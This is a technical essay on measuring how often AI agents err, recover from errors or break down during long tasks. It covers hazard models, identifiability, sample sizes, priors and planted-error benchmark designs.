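The gap is largest at about 11 steps, where the agent passes nearly all the easy tasks and fails nearly all the hard ones. It is less than one percentage point at one step and about three points at 100 steps. An evaluator using this test should therefore choose a length where the two kinds of task would give very different results, which may not be the length where the overall success rate is 50%.

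The mixture's 0.84 chance of passing 10 steps twice is also its success rate on 20-step tasks, because when the hazard on each task is constant, passing 10 steps twice is as likely as passing 20 steps once. An evaluator can therefore check for constant hazard, with any number of task types, by comparing the chance of passing twice at one length with the chance of passing once at double that length. If the two are equal at every length, the hazard within tasks is constant. A lower chance of passing twice points to a falling hazard, and a higher one to a rising hazard. In the recovery model, the chance of passing 10 steps twice is 0.78, below the 0.84 for passing 20 steps once, so the check correctly shows that the clean-finish hazard falls within each task.

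Zhao proves more generally that if the within-task shape is k, the chance of passing twice at one length equals the chance of passing once at a length 2^(1/k) times as long. The factor is 2 for a constant hazard, 4 for a shape of 0.5 and about 1.4 for a shape of 2. The result assumes that runs are independent, that difficulty multiplies the hazard, and that the distribution of difficulty is the same at every task length.

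METR's repeated runs show that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models. If success depended only on the model and the task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were.

Zhao estimated the within-task shape from the repeated runs in two public releases of METR's data. None of the main analyses gave a confidence interval entirely in the range for a declining hazard. For models with a 50% length of at least 100 minutes, many intervals were entirely in the range for a rising hazard. In the newer release, the estimate for GPT-5 implies that passing a one-hour task twice is about as likely as passing an 83-minute task once. If the hazard were constant, it would be as likely as passing a two-hour task once.

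The evidence for a rising hazard is less secure than the lack of evidence for a falling one. The hazard appeared to rise for all five of the stronger models in the older release and, in the standard analysis, for nine of the ten in the newer one. When Zhao used only the newer release's tasks with lengths from timed human attempts, this pattern held for none of the ten.

Runs launched together may also resemble each other because of something unrelated to the task, such as a server fault. In the extreme case, an agent that behaved identically on every run would pass twice with probability 0.88, whatever its recovery rate. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches. The intervals still indicated a rising hazard for all five models in the older release, but for only three of the five testable models in the newer one.

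The assumption that difficulty multiplies the hazard may also be wrong. Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2015) tested it in data on employment and price changes, using two observations per individual, and rejected it.

Even a clear result from the two-run test would not show whether the agent recovers. If two runs both passed 84% of the time, differences between tasks could explain the falling hazard, but the agent might still correct most of its errors. With a grader whose g is 0.846, the worked chain has a constant hazard of 0.46%. That chain could replace the non-recovering agent on the easy tasks without changing any results, however many times the evaluator ran each task.

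If two runs both passed 78% of the time, the hazard would have to decrease over the course of each task, but this could happen without recovery. For example, working out what a task requires may be the hardest part, and the remaining steps may be easier. An agent that errs on 3.0% of first steps, 2.2% of second steps and 1.7% of third steps, and never corrects an error, can have the same success curve and the same rate of double passes as the worked chain. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to look at what happened during the runs.

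### When longer tasks are harder or easier per step

So far, each additional step has meant more of the same task, but benchmarks such as METR's use different tasks at different lengths. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI models and found that difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose steadily for longer tasks. The more likely explanation seems to be that METR's two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Interpreting the pattern as a hazard would instead mean that agents rarely fail between the second and thirtieth minutes of a task and then start failing much more often.

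Differences between short and long tasks can make the fitted hazard fall even without recovery or hidden variation. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but a task that takes people ten times as long has only 40% of the hazard per minute. This might happen if long tasks contain hours of routine work that is slow for people but easy for AI. The fitted Weibull shape would then be 0.6. Running each task twice would not reveal that the hazard is constant within tasks, because each task would still have only one length.

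Longer tasks can also make each step harder, as in Zhao's arithmetic experiments. In one experiment, among runs that were correct through step 18, Qwen3-8B failed during steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs when the task ended at step 24 and in 13.4% when it continued to step 48. gpt-oss-20b got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points more often when the task ended there than when it continued to step 96. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect in both models.

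If agent tasks behave like the arithmetic tasks, success data will make the hazard appear to rise more within tasks than it really does. That could explain some of the rising hazard in METR's data. But the arithmetic tasks involved no tools or changing environment, so we don't know how large the effect is for agents.

Zhao also measured the hazard within a single long task, which avoids comparing tasks of different lengths. If each task had a constant or falling hazard, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least as high as the chance that two runs both got the first 24 right. In the first experiment with Qwen3-8B, it was about 50 percentage points lower, so the hazard rose within at least some of the long tasks.

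### A constant hazard with falling accuracy

Mittal found that a constant chance of success per step usually fit the success curve best, but that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 to 0.44 between the first and last thirds of long trajectories. Mittal interprets this drop as a rising hazard, which seems at first to contradict the constant-chance fit.

The curve fits do not test for a falling hazard. Mittal compared the constant-rate curve only with a straight line and a sudden threshold, and did not fit a Weibull curve with a shape parameter below 1, which would represent a falling hazard. Some of the data are also too noisy for the shape of the curve to be meaningful. For example, when following a trail of links, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 7% of runs with four steps and 33% of runs with sixteen.

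The fall in accuracy also does not show that the hazard rises. If an agent makes an error on 3% of its clean steps throughout a 30-step task and never recovers, its hazard under clean-finish scoring is constant. Yet it is on track for an average of 85% of the first ten steps and 46% of the last ten.

The two accuracy figures also suggest that the runs differed greatly. If every run had the same constant error rate and no recovery, accuracy would have to be about 0.93 in the first third to fall in the ratio 0.58 to 0.44, far above the 0.58 observed. One explanation is that about 38% of runs were wrong almost from the start and the others had a low error rate, which is plausible for data that combine models ranging from 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters. Another is that agents often made errors but corrected some of them, which would keep accuracy from falling further.

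Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered after an error, which favours the first explanation. But the average accuracy in each third of a run cannot confirm it. We would need the error rate on steps with no earlier errors to measure the hazard, and how often runs returned to a correct state after an error to measure recovery.

The steepness of the curve also depended on how much of its history the agent could see. When Mittal shortened the history but kept the number of operations and turns the same, the log-odds of success fell by 0.69 instead of 0.44 with each doubling of task length. The agent may have lost information it needed for the next step, which would raise q, or the record that would have let it notice an earlier mistake, which would lower r. Either change would make the curve steeper.

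## How much data the estimates need

Clean-finish scoring makes all three rates structurally identifiable, but a realistic number of runs can still leave the estimates too imprecise to use. In the worked chain, the clean-finish curve is the sum of a slow term, 0.921 × 0.9954^N, and a fast term, 0.079 × 0.6746^N. After 10 steps, only 2% of the fast term remains, which adds 0.15 percentage points to the curve, so data from longer tasks show only the height and decay of the slow term. Agents with quite different rates can have the same slow term.

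| q | r | b | Recovery probability | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.139 | 0.046 | 75% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 84.0% | 58.0% |
| 0.030 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 83% | 97.0% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 58.0% |
| 0.068 | 0.682 | 0.055 | 93% | 93.2% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 58.0% |

The highest recovery rate is almost five times the lowest, but the three curves differ by less than 0.1 points from 20 steps onward, so the agents can be distinguished only by their results on short tasks.

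An evaluator who records length in human minutes may not have any short tasks in this sense. If the agent takes five steps for each minute of human work, a two-minute task already has ten steps, and the fast term is negligible. The slow term then gives a hazard per minute, which the evaluator cannot convert into a hazard per step without counting steps. The number of steps per minute may also change with task length. Baltazar-Larios and Quintos (2025), in *Parameter Estimation for Time-Scaled Inhomogeneous Phase-Type Distributions from Discrete Observations*, model this kind of problem as a Markov chain whose clock speeds up or slows down. They estimate the clock along with the rates, using records of each patient's state at several clinic visits. An evaluator with only final results would have to estimate both from the success curve.

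Wide buckets cause a similar loss. Suppose the shortest bucket contains equal numbers of tasks of each length from 1 to 10 steps. The three agents in the table would pass 92.6%, 91.4% and 90.0% of them. Khanal and colleagues ran each model 297 times per bucket under each scaffold (99 tasks, three attempts each). Even if the attempts were independent, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) would be about 1.6 points, which is larger than the gap between neighbouring agents. Khanal and colleagues also estimate how many tool calls a correct solution to each task needs, which would be a better measure of length here.

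### A sample-size calculation

The simplest estimate of the recovery rate uses the first two points of the clean-finish curve:

r = [success(2) − success(1)²] / [1 − success(1)]

In the worked chain, the numerator is 0.0075 and the denominator is 0.03, so modest errors in the success rates have a large effect on r.

Suppose the evaluator makes 1,000 runs at one step and 1,000 at two. The standard error of a success rate s from n runs is √(s(1 − s)/n), which gives 0.0054 at one step and 0.0070 at two. An error in success(2) changes the estimate of r by about 33 times as much (1/0.03), and an error in success(1) changes it by about 56 times as much in the opposite direction. The two contributions to the standard error of r are 0.0070 × 33.3 = 0.23 and 0.0054 × 56.3 = 0.30. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the standard error of r is about 0.38, which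 is larger than the true value of 0.25.

The evaluator must shrink the standard error by a factor of 15.3 to reach 0.025, a tenth of the true value. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so this takes 15.3² ≈ 235 times as many runs, or about 235,000 at each length.

Estimating r takes far fewer runs if the evaluator can see the agent's state at every step. Each step that begins in the error state is a direct trial of recovery, with a 25% chance of success. After m such steps, the standard error of r is √(0.25 × 0.75/m), which is 0.025 when m is 300. A 100-step run of the worked chain is in the error state for 7.2 steps on average, so 42 runs are enough for this precision, compared with 470,000 for the two-point estimate.

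Fitting several lengths jointly does much better than the two-point estimate, as long as the lengths are far apart. The table gives approximate standard errors for three sets of data.

| Data | q (true 0.03) | r (true 0.25) | b (true 0.05) | Recovery probability (true 83%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs each at 1, 2 and 3 steps | 0.005 | 0.38 | 2.8 | Over 100 points |
| 1,000 runs each at 1, 10 and 100 steps | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.011 | 3 points |
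| 42 runs of 100 steps, state seen at every step | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 4 points |

The first row is useless because an error of 2.8 in b is larger than the whole range of a probability, 0 to 1. In the second row, the 10-step and 100-step runs measure the height and decay of the slow term, and the one-step runs provide the third number needed. About 10,500 runs at each of these lengths would reduce the standard error of r to 0.025.

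The second row also shows that the recovery probability can be easier to estimate than the recovery rate. The recovery probability depends mainly on the ratio of the long-run hazard to q, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how quickly errors end. An evaluator who can collect final results from 3,000 runs could reasonably try to estimate the recovery probability but not r.

These standard errors measure only random error. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks that has the same clean-finish curve, the agent never recovers, but fitting the three-state chain to that mixture would still give a recovery probability of 83%, give or take 3 points.

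### Why sums of exponentials are hard to separate

A success curve from a hidden chain is usually a sum of decaying exponentials, and such sums are notoriously hard to take apart. Cornelius Lanczos published the classic example in 1956. He calculated 24 values of

f(x) = 0.0951e^(−x) + 0.8607e^(−3x) + 1.5576e^(−5x)

at intervals of 0.05 and rounded them to two decimals. He then found that two exponentials, with decay rates of 1.58 and 4.45, fitted the rounded values about as well as the three he had started with. The sum 0.305e^(−1.58x) + 2.202e^(−4.45x) stays within 0.007 of the original over the whole range. Somebody who saw only the data would get the wrong number of terms as well as the wrong rates.

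The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now uses the same function to test curve-fitting software. The only error in its three datasets is rounding. With values given to 14 digits (*Lanczos1*), the best fit has the correct first amplitude, 0.0951. With six digits (*Lanczos2*), the amplitude is 0.0963, and with five (*Lanczos3*), it is 0.0868, which is 9% too low. For comparison, an evaluator would need about 10,800 runs at each length to measure a 90% success rate as precisely as a number rounded to two decimals.

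The difficulty comes from not knowing the decay rates. Kaufmann notes in *Fitting a Sum of Exponentials to Numerical Data* that finding the amplitudes is usually a well-behaved linear problem if we already know the rates, and an ill-conditioned one if we don't, meaning that tiny changes in the data cause large changes in the answer. Exponentials with similar rates have nearly the same shape, so a little more of one can make up for a little less of another.

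The two terms in the worked chain are easy to tell apart, because the slow term takes 150 steps to halve and the fast term takes less than two, but the fast term is small. An agent with two kinds of error has fast terms that are both small and hard to tell apart. Suppose the fast term were an equal mixture of 0.80^N and 0.70^N, with the same total height of 0.079. Replacing the mixture with a single 0.75^N would change the success curve by at most 0.1 percentage points. At a success rate of 90%, a standard error of half that size requires 360,000 runs per length. In practice, an evaluator will not be able to count the kinds of error from a success curve.

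### Simulating and refitting

Before trusting a fit, an evaluator can check whether the method recovers rates that are already known. This check comes first because it needs no theory and tests the software as well as the data:

1. Choose plausible values of q, r and b.
2. Simulate results with the same task lengths and numbers of runs as the real data.
3. Fit the chain to the simulated results, using the same software and settings.
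4. Repeat a few hundred times and compare the estimates with the chosen values.

With 1,000 runs at one step and 1,000 at two steps, roughly 28% of simulated data sets from the example chain would give a negative estimate of the recovery rate r. Software that restricts r to values between 0 and 1 would report most of these estimates as exactly zero, and an evaluator with only one data set might conclude that the agent never recovers.

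Precision depends on the true rates, so the evaluator should repeat the exercise with several sets of rates. With the same 2,000 runs, the standard error of r is about 1.1 for the low-error agent (q = 0.005), nearly three times as large as for the error-prone agent. It is larger because the low-error agent rarely makes errors, so its runs provide little information about what happens after one.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies a test of this kind to a method that fits Markov chains to step-by-step records of agents. For each of seven agent designs, the researchers generated 400 runs from a known chain, fitted a new chain to half of them, and predicted how soon the other half would succeed. The predicted share of successes by any step was never off by more than 5.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that the method predicts success times, but weaker evidence that it recovers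 the transition probabilities, because different chains can produce the same success times. To test estimates of hidden rates, step 4 therefore has to compare the rates themselves.

### The Fisher information matrix

Simulation reveals that an estimate is imprecise but not always why. The Fisher information matrix helps with this. It measures how sharply the likelihood (the probability of the observed data under given rates) falls as the rates move away from the best fit. For pass-or-fail data, the entry for two rates x and y is

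sum over lengths N of: runs(N) × [∂success(N)/∂x] × [∂success(N)/∂y] / [success(N) × (1 − success(N))]

The diagonal of the inverse matrix gives approximate variances for the estimates, and their square roots are the standard errors. In the table of designs above, the rows based on final results come from this calculation.

If the rates are not structurally identifiable, the matrix is singular, meaning it has an eigenvalue of zero and no inverse. The matching eigenvector gives the change in the rates that cannot be detected from the data. For the worked chain under survival scoring, this eigenvector is proportional to (1, 2/3, −5/3) for q, r and b. Raising q by 0.003 and r by 0.002 while lowering b by 0.005 leaves the curve almost unchanged. The sum q + r + b stays at 0.33, and the product qb falls only from 0.0015 to 0.001485.

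*A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) proposes a definition of practical identifiability and proves that all the parameters meet it exactly when the Fisher matrix is invertible. An evaluator of agents needs a stricter test based on the size of the standard errors. With 1,000 runs at one, two and three steps, the matrix is invertible but the standard error of b is 2.8. Invertibility may also be hard to check numerically, because a very small eigenvalue is hard to distinguish from zero.

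The matrix also describes the likelihood only close to the best fit, so when a standard error is large compared with the range a rate can take, it is safer to look at the likelihood further from that fit. Wang and Hao (2026), in *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling*, point out that the matrix leaves out part of the curvature even close to the best fit. In a model of HIV infection, this omission led to uncertainty estimates that were wrong by more than a factor of ten. They propose a corrected matrix that takes little extra computation.

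### Profile likelihoods

A profile likelihood shows which values of a single rate are consistent with the data. To profile r, the evaluator fixes it at some value, refits q and b, and records how much worse the fit is than the overall best, usually measured as twice the drop in log-likelihood. Repeating this for many values of r gives a curve with its lowest point at the best estimate. The values of r for which the curve stays below 3.84 form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

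*Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models* (Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, 2009) shows how to diagnose both kinds of non-identifiability from the shape of this curve. A completely flat profile means the parameter is structurally non-identifiable. If the profile has a lowest point but never crosses the threshold on one or both sides, the parameter is practically non-identifiable. If the profile crosses the threshold on both sides, the interval has two ends, and the evaluator can judge whether it is narrow enough.

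Their example was a model of a signalling pathway in cells, with seven parameters. Four had flat profiles because concentrations were measured only in arbitrary units. A fifth, the rate at which a protein enters the cell nucleus, had a one-sided profile. Its 68% interval began at 0.07 and had no upper limit. The interval calculated from the curvature at the best fit ran from 0.07 to 1.4, which looks ordinary. Curvature-based intervals for a structurally identifiable parameter are always finite, so they cannot be used to detect a missing upper limit.

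Agents' rates are probabilities, so their profiles look slightly different. Under survival scoring with a very large number of runs, the profile of r in the worked chain is flat from 0 to 0.2525 and then rises steeply. The flat stretch is the range of recovery rates that fit the curve equally well. An evaluator who finds such a stretch should report its two ends rather than a single value. The refitted rates are worth plotting too. As q moves along its own flat profile, the refitted b follows b = 0.0015/q, so the evaluator can see without any algebra that the data determine the product qb.

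The small clean-finish example has a one-sided profile. Suppose 970 of 1,000 runs pass at one step and 948 of 1,000 at two. The best estimate of r is 0.24. Lowering r to zero raises the profile by only 0.33, far below the threshold of 3.84, but raising r to about 0.84 brings the profile to that threshold. The evaluator should report that r is probably below 0.84 and that the data are compatible with no recovery. The Fisher matrix would give 0.24 ± 0.75, an interval that includes impossible negative values.

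The profile can also help plan the next test. Raue and colleagues recommend comparing the model's predictions along the profile and measuring where they differ most. In the example, the predicted success rate at 10 steps is 76% if r is zero and can be as high as 96% if r is 0.84. A few hundred runs at that length would rule out much of the range. The evaluator can add simulated results for the proposed test and redraw the profile before doing real runs. Raue and colleagues did this with two hypothetical measurements, and the nuclear import rate became identifiable. However, one of the four parameters with flat profiles remained practically non-identifiable, so removing a structural problem did not guarantee a usable estimate.

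Profiles take more computation than a Fisher matrix because each point requires a new fit. With three rates this hardly matters.

### How a prior can hide the problem

Bayesian methods combine the likelihood with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the rates before seeing the data. The result is a posterior distribution, which software will produce even when the data contain no information about a given rate. *Bayesian survival analysis with INLA* (2022) warns that when a model is non-identifiable, the posterior reproduces the prior without any visible failure.

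Suppose an evaluator has unlimited survival data from the worked chain and chooses a prior for r centred on 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The posterior for r is then also centred on 0.10, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.14. This interval excludes the true value of 0.25, and it is narrow only because the prior is narrow. If the evaluator centres the prior on 0.20 instead, the posterior moves to about 0.21.

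Even with a flat prior, the estimated recovery probability depends on which quantities the prior is flat over. With the same survival data, the median estimate is 86% if all values of q, r and b get equal prior weight, and 52% if all values of q, b and the recovery probability do. Both choices sound neutral, and the data give no basis for choosing between them. As before, the data show only that the recovery probability is between 0% and 94.5%.

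Florens and Simoni (2021) show in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* that a prior can make a parameter identified in the formal Bayesian sense even when the data alone do not identify it. When a paper claims that a Bayesian model is identified, it is therefore worth checking how much of the identification comes from the prior.

Refitting the model with a different prior can show whether the estimates depend mainly on the prior. *Incorporating additional evidence as prior information to resolve non-identifiability* (2024) does this for an infection model, using weak to strong priors on two parameters. The estimates depended heavily on the choice of prior, which showed that the data did little to constrain them. For an agent's recovery rate, a reasonable test would use at least two priors with different centres and one much wider prior. *Sensitivity analysis for Bayesian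 hierarchical models* (2013) gives a formal measure of how much the posterior changes when the prior changes slightly, which is convenient for models with many parameters.

When there are few data, a strong prior can also move the estimate of an identifiable rate, but more data will eventually outweigh it. With 42 runs in which the evaluator sees every state, the prior centred on 0.10 would pull the estimate of r down to about 0.16. With 4,200 such runs, the estimate would be 0.248. With survival data, it would remain at 0.10 however many runs the evaluator added.

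A posterior can be narrower than the prior and still depend heavily on it. If the evaluator starts with a flat prior for the recovery rate r between 0 and 1, survival data will cut the range to between 0 and 0.2525, but the prior still determines the answer within that range.

Practical non-identifiability can also mislead a Bayesian analysis in another way. Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2012), in *Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology*, fitted a model of a hormone receptor and gave every parameter a flat prior across ten orders of magnitude. For one parameter with a one-sided profile, most of the posterior samples were more than 60 times larger than the best-fitting value. The fit was somewhat worse there, but the region was so wide that it contained most of the probability. With more data, the samples gathered close to the original best fit. Raue and colleagues advise sampling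 from the posterior only once profiles show that the parameters are identifiable.

Smoothing can have the same effect as a prior without the analyst noticing. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* adds one to every count when it estimates transition probabilities, so that no transition gets a probability of zero. This is equivalent to a flat prior over the possible next states. In the three-state chain, an agent that never entered the error state during testing would get an estimate of one third each for recovering, staying in error and failing for good. Its estimated probability of eventually recovering would then be 50%. The problem would be visible in the 95% interval for r, which runs from 1% to 84%, but not in a table of point estimates. A quick check is to add 0.1 to each count instead of 1. If an estimate changes noticeably, there are too few observations of that state.

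## Choosing intermediate observations

An evaluator learns far more from watching a run than from its final grade, but labelling every step takes a lot of work. To reduce that work, reviewers can note only when each error starts and ends, a grader can check the same run at several points, or the evaluator can start runs from an error.

### Labelling every step

If reviewers label every step, we can estimate each rate by dividing the number of times the transition happened by the time at risk, which is the number of steps on which it could have happened. Suppose they label 20 runs of up to 100 steps and get these counts.

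| State at the start of the step | Steps | Next state clean | Next state error | Next state failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,500 | 1,455 | 45 | 0 |
| Error | 140 | 35 | 98 | 7 |

The error rate is 45/1,500 = 0.03, the recovery rate is 35/140 = 0.25, and the breakdown rate b is 7/140 = 0.05. Because there were only seven breakdowns, the 95% interval for b is wide, from about 2% to 10%.

Three of the 45 errors were still open when their runs ended. Their steps count toward the time at risk, because the agent could have recovered at any step, but the errors count as neither recoveries nor breakdowns. The agent recovered from 35 of the other 42, so the recovery probability is 83%. Dividing by all 45 errors would give 78%, and the gap would be wider in shorter runs.

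The zero in the table is also evidence against a possibility that clean-finish data could not rule out, that the agent corrects every error but fails directly on one clean step in 200. Such an agent would have failed directly seven or eight times in 1,500 clean steps, but the reviewers saw no direct failures.

Reviewers should choose runs at random rather than read only the failures. In the worked chain, runs that fail within 100 steps contain about one corrected error for each fatal one, so an evaluator who labelled only those runs would estimate the recovery probability at 49% instead of 83%.

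Step labels also allow a direct test of the chain. If agents correct 25% of new errors at the next step but only 2% of errors that are ten steps old, the model needs more than one error state.

### Automatic labels and TraceToChain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable*, from April 2026, describes a program called TraceToChain that labels steps automatically. It turns each step into a list of features, such as the type of tool, any error code and whether the agent was retrying. A clustering algorithm groups similar steps, and each group becomes a state. TraceToChain estimates transition probabilities from smoothed counts of moves between states. If a run stops early, TraceToChain uses the moves up to that point.

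The program also checks the fitted chain by comparing its predicted distribution of success times with the observed one, and by testing whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one would improve its predictions.

The predicted success curves came within 5.3 percentage points of the observed ones in a test that used only simulated runs. The researchers leave tests on real coding and customer-service runs to future work.

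Even on real runs, a close match would not validate the transition probabilities. In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers simulated 15 data sets in which the next state depended on the last two states, which violates the program's basic assumption. The comparison of success times accepted all 15, and only the test for extra memory rejected them. The estimates of individual probabilities were also imprecise. In the paper's examples, a typical 95% interval was about 11 percentage points wide, which would be far too wide for estimating a breakdown rate of 5%.

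A separate problem is that TraceToChain's states correspond to activities such as planning, calling a tool and retrying. An agent can plan fluently from a wrong assumption, so the rate of moving from "retry" to "plan" is not a recovery rate. The researchers acknowledge that there is no single correct way to turn runs into states.

Human reviewers can also mislabel the states and still get rates that reproduce the survival curve. If they marked only the errors that later proved fatal in runs of the worked chain, they would find an error rate of 0.0046, a breakdown rate of 0.30 and no recoveries. A chain with those rates correctly predicts 63.9% survival at 100 steps and stays within about 0.1 percentage points of the true curve at every shorter length. But the agent corrects five of every six errors. Reviewers therefore need a definition of an error that they can apply without knowing how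 the run ended.

### Recording when errors start and end

Duan and colleagues recorded errors rather than labelling every step. Their dataset, ReInBench, combines OSWorld, a set of desktop and browser tasks, with a separate set of web tasks. For each error, it gives the step where the error began and the steps, if any, where the agent visibly noticed the problem and where it recovered. If an error came back after a confirmed recovery, reviewers counted it as a new error, as in the three-state chain. They counted repeated failed repairs as part of the same error.

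Agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors, including 54.8% of those on OSWorld. These shares somewhat underestimate the recovery probability, r/(r + b), because some errors were still unresolved when the runs ended. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Easier tasks do not explain the gap, because Sonnet 4.5 also had the higher share (64.4% versus 43.8%) on tasks where all three OSWorld models made errors.

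The recovery times estimate r + b, not r, because an open error in the chain ends with probability r + b at each step, and how long it has lasted does not affect whether it ends in recovery or breakdown. The median recovery on OSWorld took two steps, which implies that r + b is between 0.29 and 0.50. Since 54.8% of errors ended in recovery, the recovery rate is between 0.16 and 0.27 and the breakdown rate is between 0.13 and 0.23. Estimating q would also require the number of clean steps. The 1,202 errors in 986 OSWorld runs give only an average of 1.2 errors per run.

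These estimates assume a single error state, but the slowest recoveries are hard to reconcile with that assumption. One took 78 steps on OSWorld, and another took 48 on the web tasks. If r + b is at least 0.29, the slowest of the 600 OSWorld recoveries with a measured time should take about 20 steps, and the chance that any of them would take 78 is less than one in a hundred million. A second, slower error state would explain these recoveries. For example, if 5% of recoveries came from a state that the agent had a 5% chance of leaving at each step, the slowest would take about 78 steps and the median would still be two.

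*Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that once a coding agent's recovery attempt has gone on much longer than a typical successful one, continuing rarely helps. A chain with one error state doesn't capture this, because in such a chain an error that has lasted 20 steps is as likely to end in recovery as a new one.

In ReInBench, when reviewers could tell that an agent had noticed its error, the agent had usually noticed it within about one step. The time from noticing to recovery varied much more, so slow detection does not seem to be the main cause of the long recoveries.

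Duan and colleagues also looked at 613 pairs of errors in which the agent recovered from the earlier error before the later one began. Agents recovered from the later error in 76.0% of pairs where both errors were of the same type and in 47.5% where the types differed. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the earlier recovery.

Differences between error types could produce a similar gap without any learning. Suppose easy and hard errors are equally common, and the agent corrects 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. The pairs include only cases where the agent corrected the earlier error, so most of the earlier errors are easy. The agent would then correct the later error in 77% of same-type pairs and 33% of different-type pairs. With either learning or a mixture of types, a single recovery rate does not describe the agent well, so reviewers should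 record the type of each error.

The final grades also don't fit the chain. Among runs with at least one error, the pass rate was 60.0% when the agent had recovered from every error and 20.6% when it had recovered from none. If the labels were complete and the three-state chain were right, every run in the fully recovered group would have ended clean and passed. Reviewers may have missed some errors, or some agents may have failed directly from the clean state. The 20.6% pass rate suggests that the graders passed some runs with an uncorrected error, so g is probably at least 0.2 on these tasks.

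Recording only whether each run contained any error takes even less work. The share of runs with no error after N steps is (1 − q)^N. At 10 steps, this is 74% for the error-prone agent and 95% for the low-error agent, so reading about 50 transcripts would usually distinguish them. This share determines q, and an ordinary survival curve then determines r and b.

*Failure as a Process* reports that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. For runs that finish 100 steps in the clean state, the corresponding share is 92% for the error-prone agent and 4% for the low-error agent. Calculating an error rate from this share also requires the success rate and the number of steps, but a share as high as 71% is strong evidence that agents correct errors.

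### Starting runs from an error

Planted errors change what the final result determines. When a run starts in the error state, the equations for the clean and error generating functions become

C = z[(1 − q)C + rE]

E = 1 + z[qC + (1 − r − b)E]

The 1 has moved from the clean equation to the error equation. Under survival scoring, the generating function is now

[1 − z(1 − q − r)] / [1 − z(2 − q − r − b) + z²(1 − q − r − b + qb)]

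The denominator is the same as for a clean start, so it gives q + r + b = 0.33 and qb = 0.0015. The numerator gives q + r = 0.28. Subtracting gives b = 0.05, dividing 0.0015 by b gives q = 0.03, and r is then 0.25. Survival scoring now determines all three rates unless the agent never recovers. In that case, the agent never returns to the clean state, so its error rate has no effect.

The first three steps give the same answer by hand. After one step, 5% of runs have failed, so b = 0.05. A run that fails at step 2 has stayed in error and then broken down, with probability (1 − r − b) × b = 0.035, which gives r = 0.25. A run that fails at step 3 has either stayed in error for two steps or recovered and immediately erred again:

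[(1 − r − b)² + rq] × b = 0.024875

Solving this gives q = 0.03. The path that depends on q accounts for only 0.04% of runs, so in practice an evaluator should estimate q from ordinary runs.

With clean-finish scoring, the generating function is instead rz divided by the same denominator. After one step, 25% of runs are clean, so r = 0.25. The denominator then gives q + b = 0.08 and qb = 0.0015, so one of q and b is 0.03 and the other is 0.05, but these data don't show which is which. The recovery probability is therefore either 83% or 89%. Ordinary one-step runs would distinguish the two cases, because 97% of them pass if q is 0.03 and 95% if it is 0.05.

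A partly lenient grader can leave a similar ambiguity. With g = 0.5, the worked example has the same curve after a planted error as the high-error agent (q = 0.1, r = 0.215, b = 0.015). Ordinary runs with the same grader would again distinguish the two. An evaluator can measure g by planting errors, grading the results before the agent takes a step, and taking the share that pass.

Planted errors are efficient because the evaluator does not have to wait for the agent to make a mistake. With clean-finish scoring, 300 one-step runs estimate r with a standard error of 0.025. Survival scoring is harder to use because an evaluator can rarely tell after one step that a run can no longer recover. It suits failures that are immediately obvious, such as a crash or the deletion of an irreplaceable file.

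Measuring complete recoveries takes more agent calls. In *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, observing one complete recovery took 21 calls for GPT-6.1-sol and 415 for Llama-3.3-70B, including those in unsuccessful attempts.

Restarted runs can also fail for reasons unrelated to the planted error. Xu and colleagues restarted agents from failed checkpoints 864 times, and 487 of those runs ended because the model did not follow the test's protocol. Only 364 received a result from the grader. Counting the protocol failures as breakdowns would greatly inflate b, so the evaluator should record why each run ended.

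### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

One way to make planted errors realistic is to use mistakes that agents have actually made. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs by six models on long computer tasks. Annotators found the decisive error in each run and repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes. The researchers then replayed the run to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the error and let the same model take over. This gave 2,250 starting points.

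The recovery rates were much lower than in ReInBench. GPT-5.5 recovered from 21.7% of its starting points and Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7%. However, the two studies measured different things, since Hu and colleagues required the agent to complete the whole task, while Duan and colleagues checked only whether it had resolved the error.

Hu and colleagues also took their errors only from failed runs and defined the decisive error as one that the agent never undid. This selection would not bias the estimated recovery probability if there were only one error state, because a new attempt would have the same chance of recovery whatever happened the first time. With several error types, however, the estimate can be far too low. For example, the mixed-error agent corrects five of every six errors, but the decisive errors in its failed runs would all be serious ones, which it never corrects, so replaying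 them would give a recovery probability of zero.

The type of error had a large effect on recovery. Only 19% of the decisive errors were slips in execution, such as clicking the wrong button or mistyping. The rest came from misreading the screen, planning badly, or stopping at the wrong time. When agents took over immediately after the error and received no hints, they recovered from 33 of 118 execution slips (28%) and from 15 of the 501 other errors (3%). They never recovered from a planning error. Slips are easy to plant, but an evaluator who planted only slips would greatly overestimate recovery from this mix of errors.

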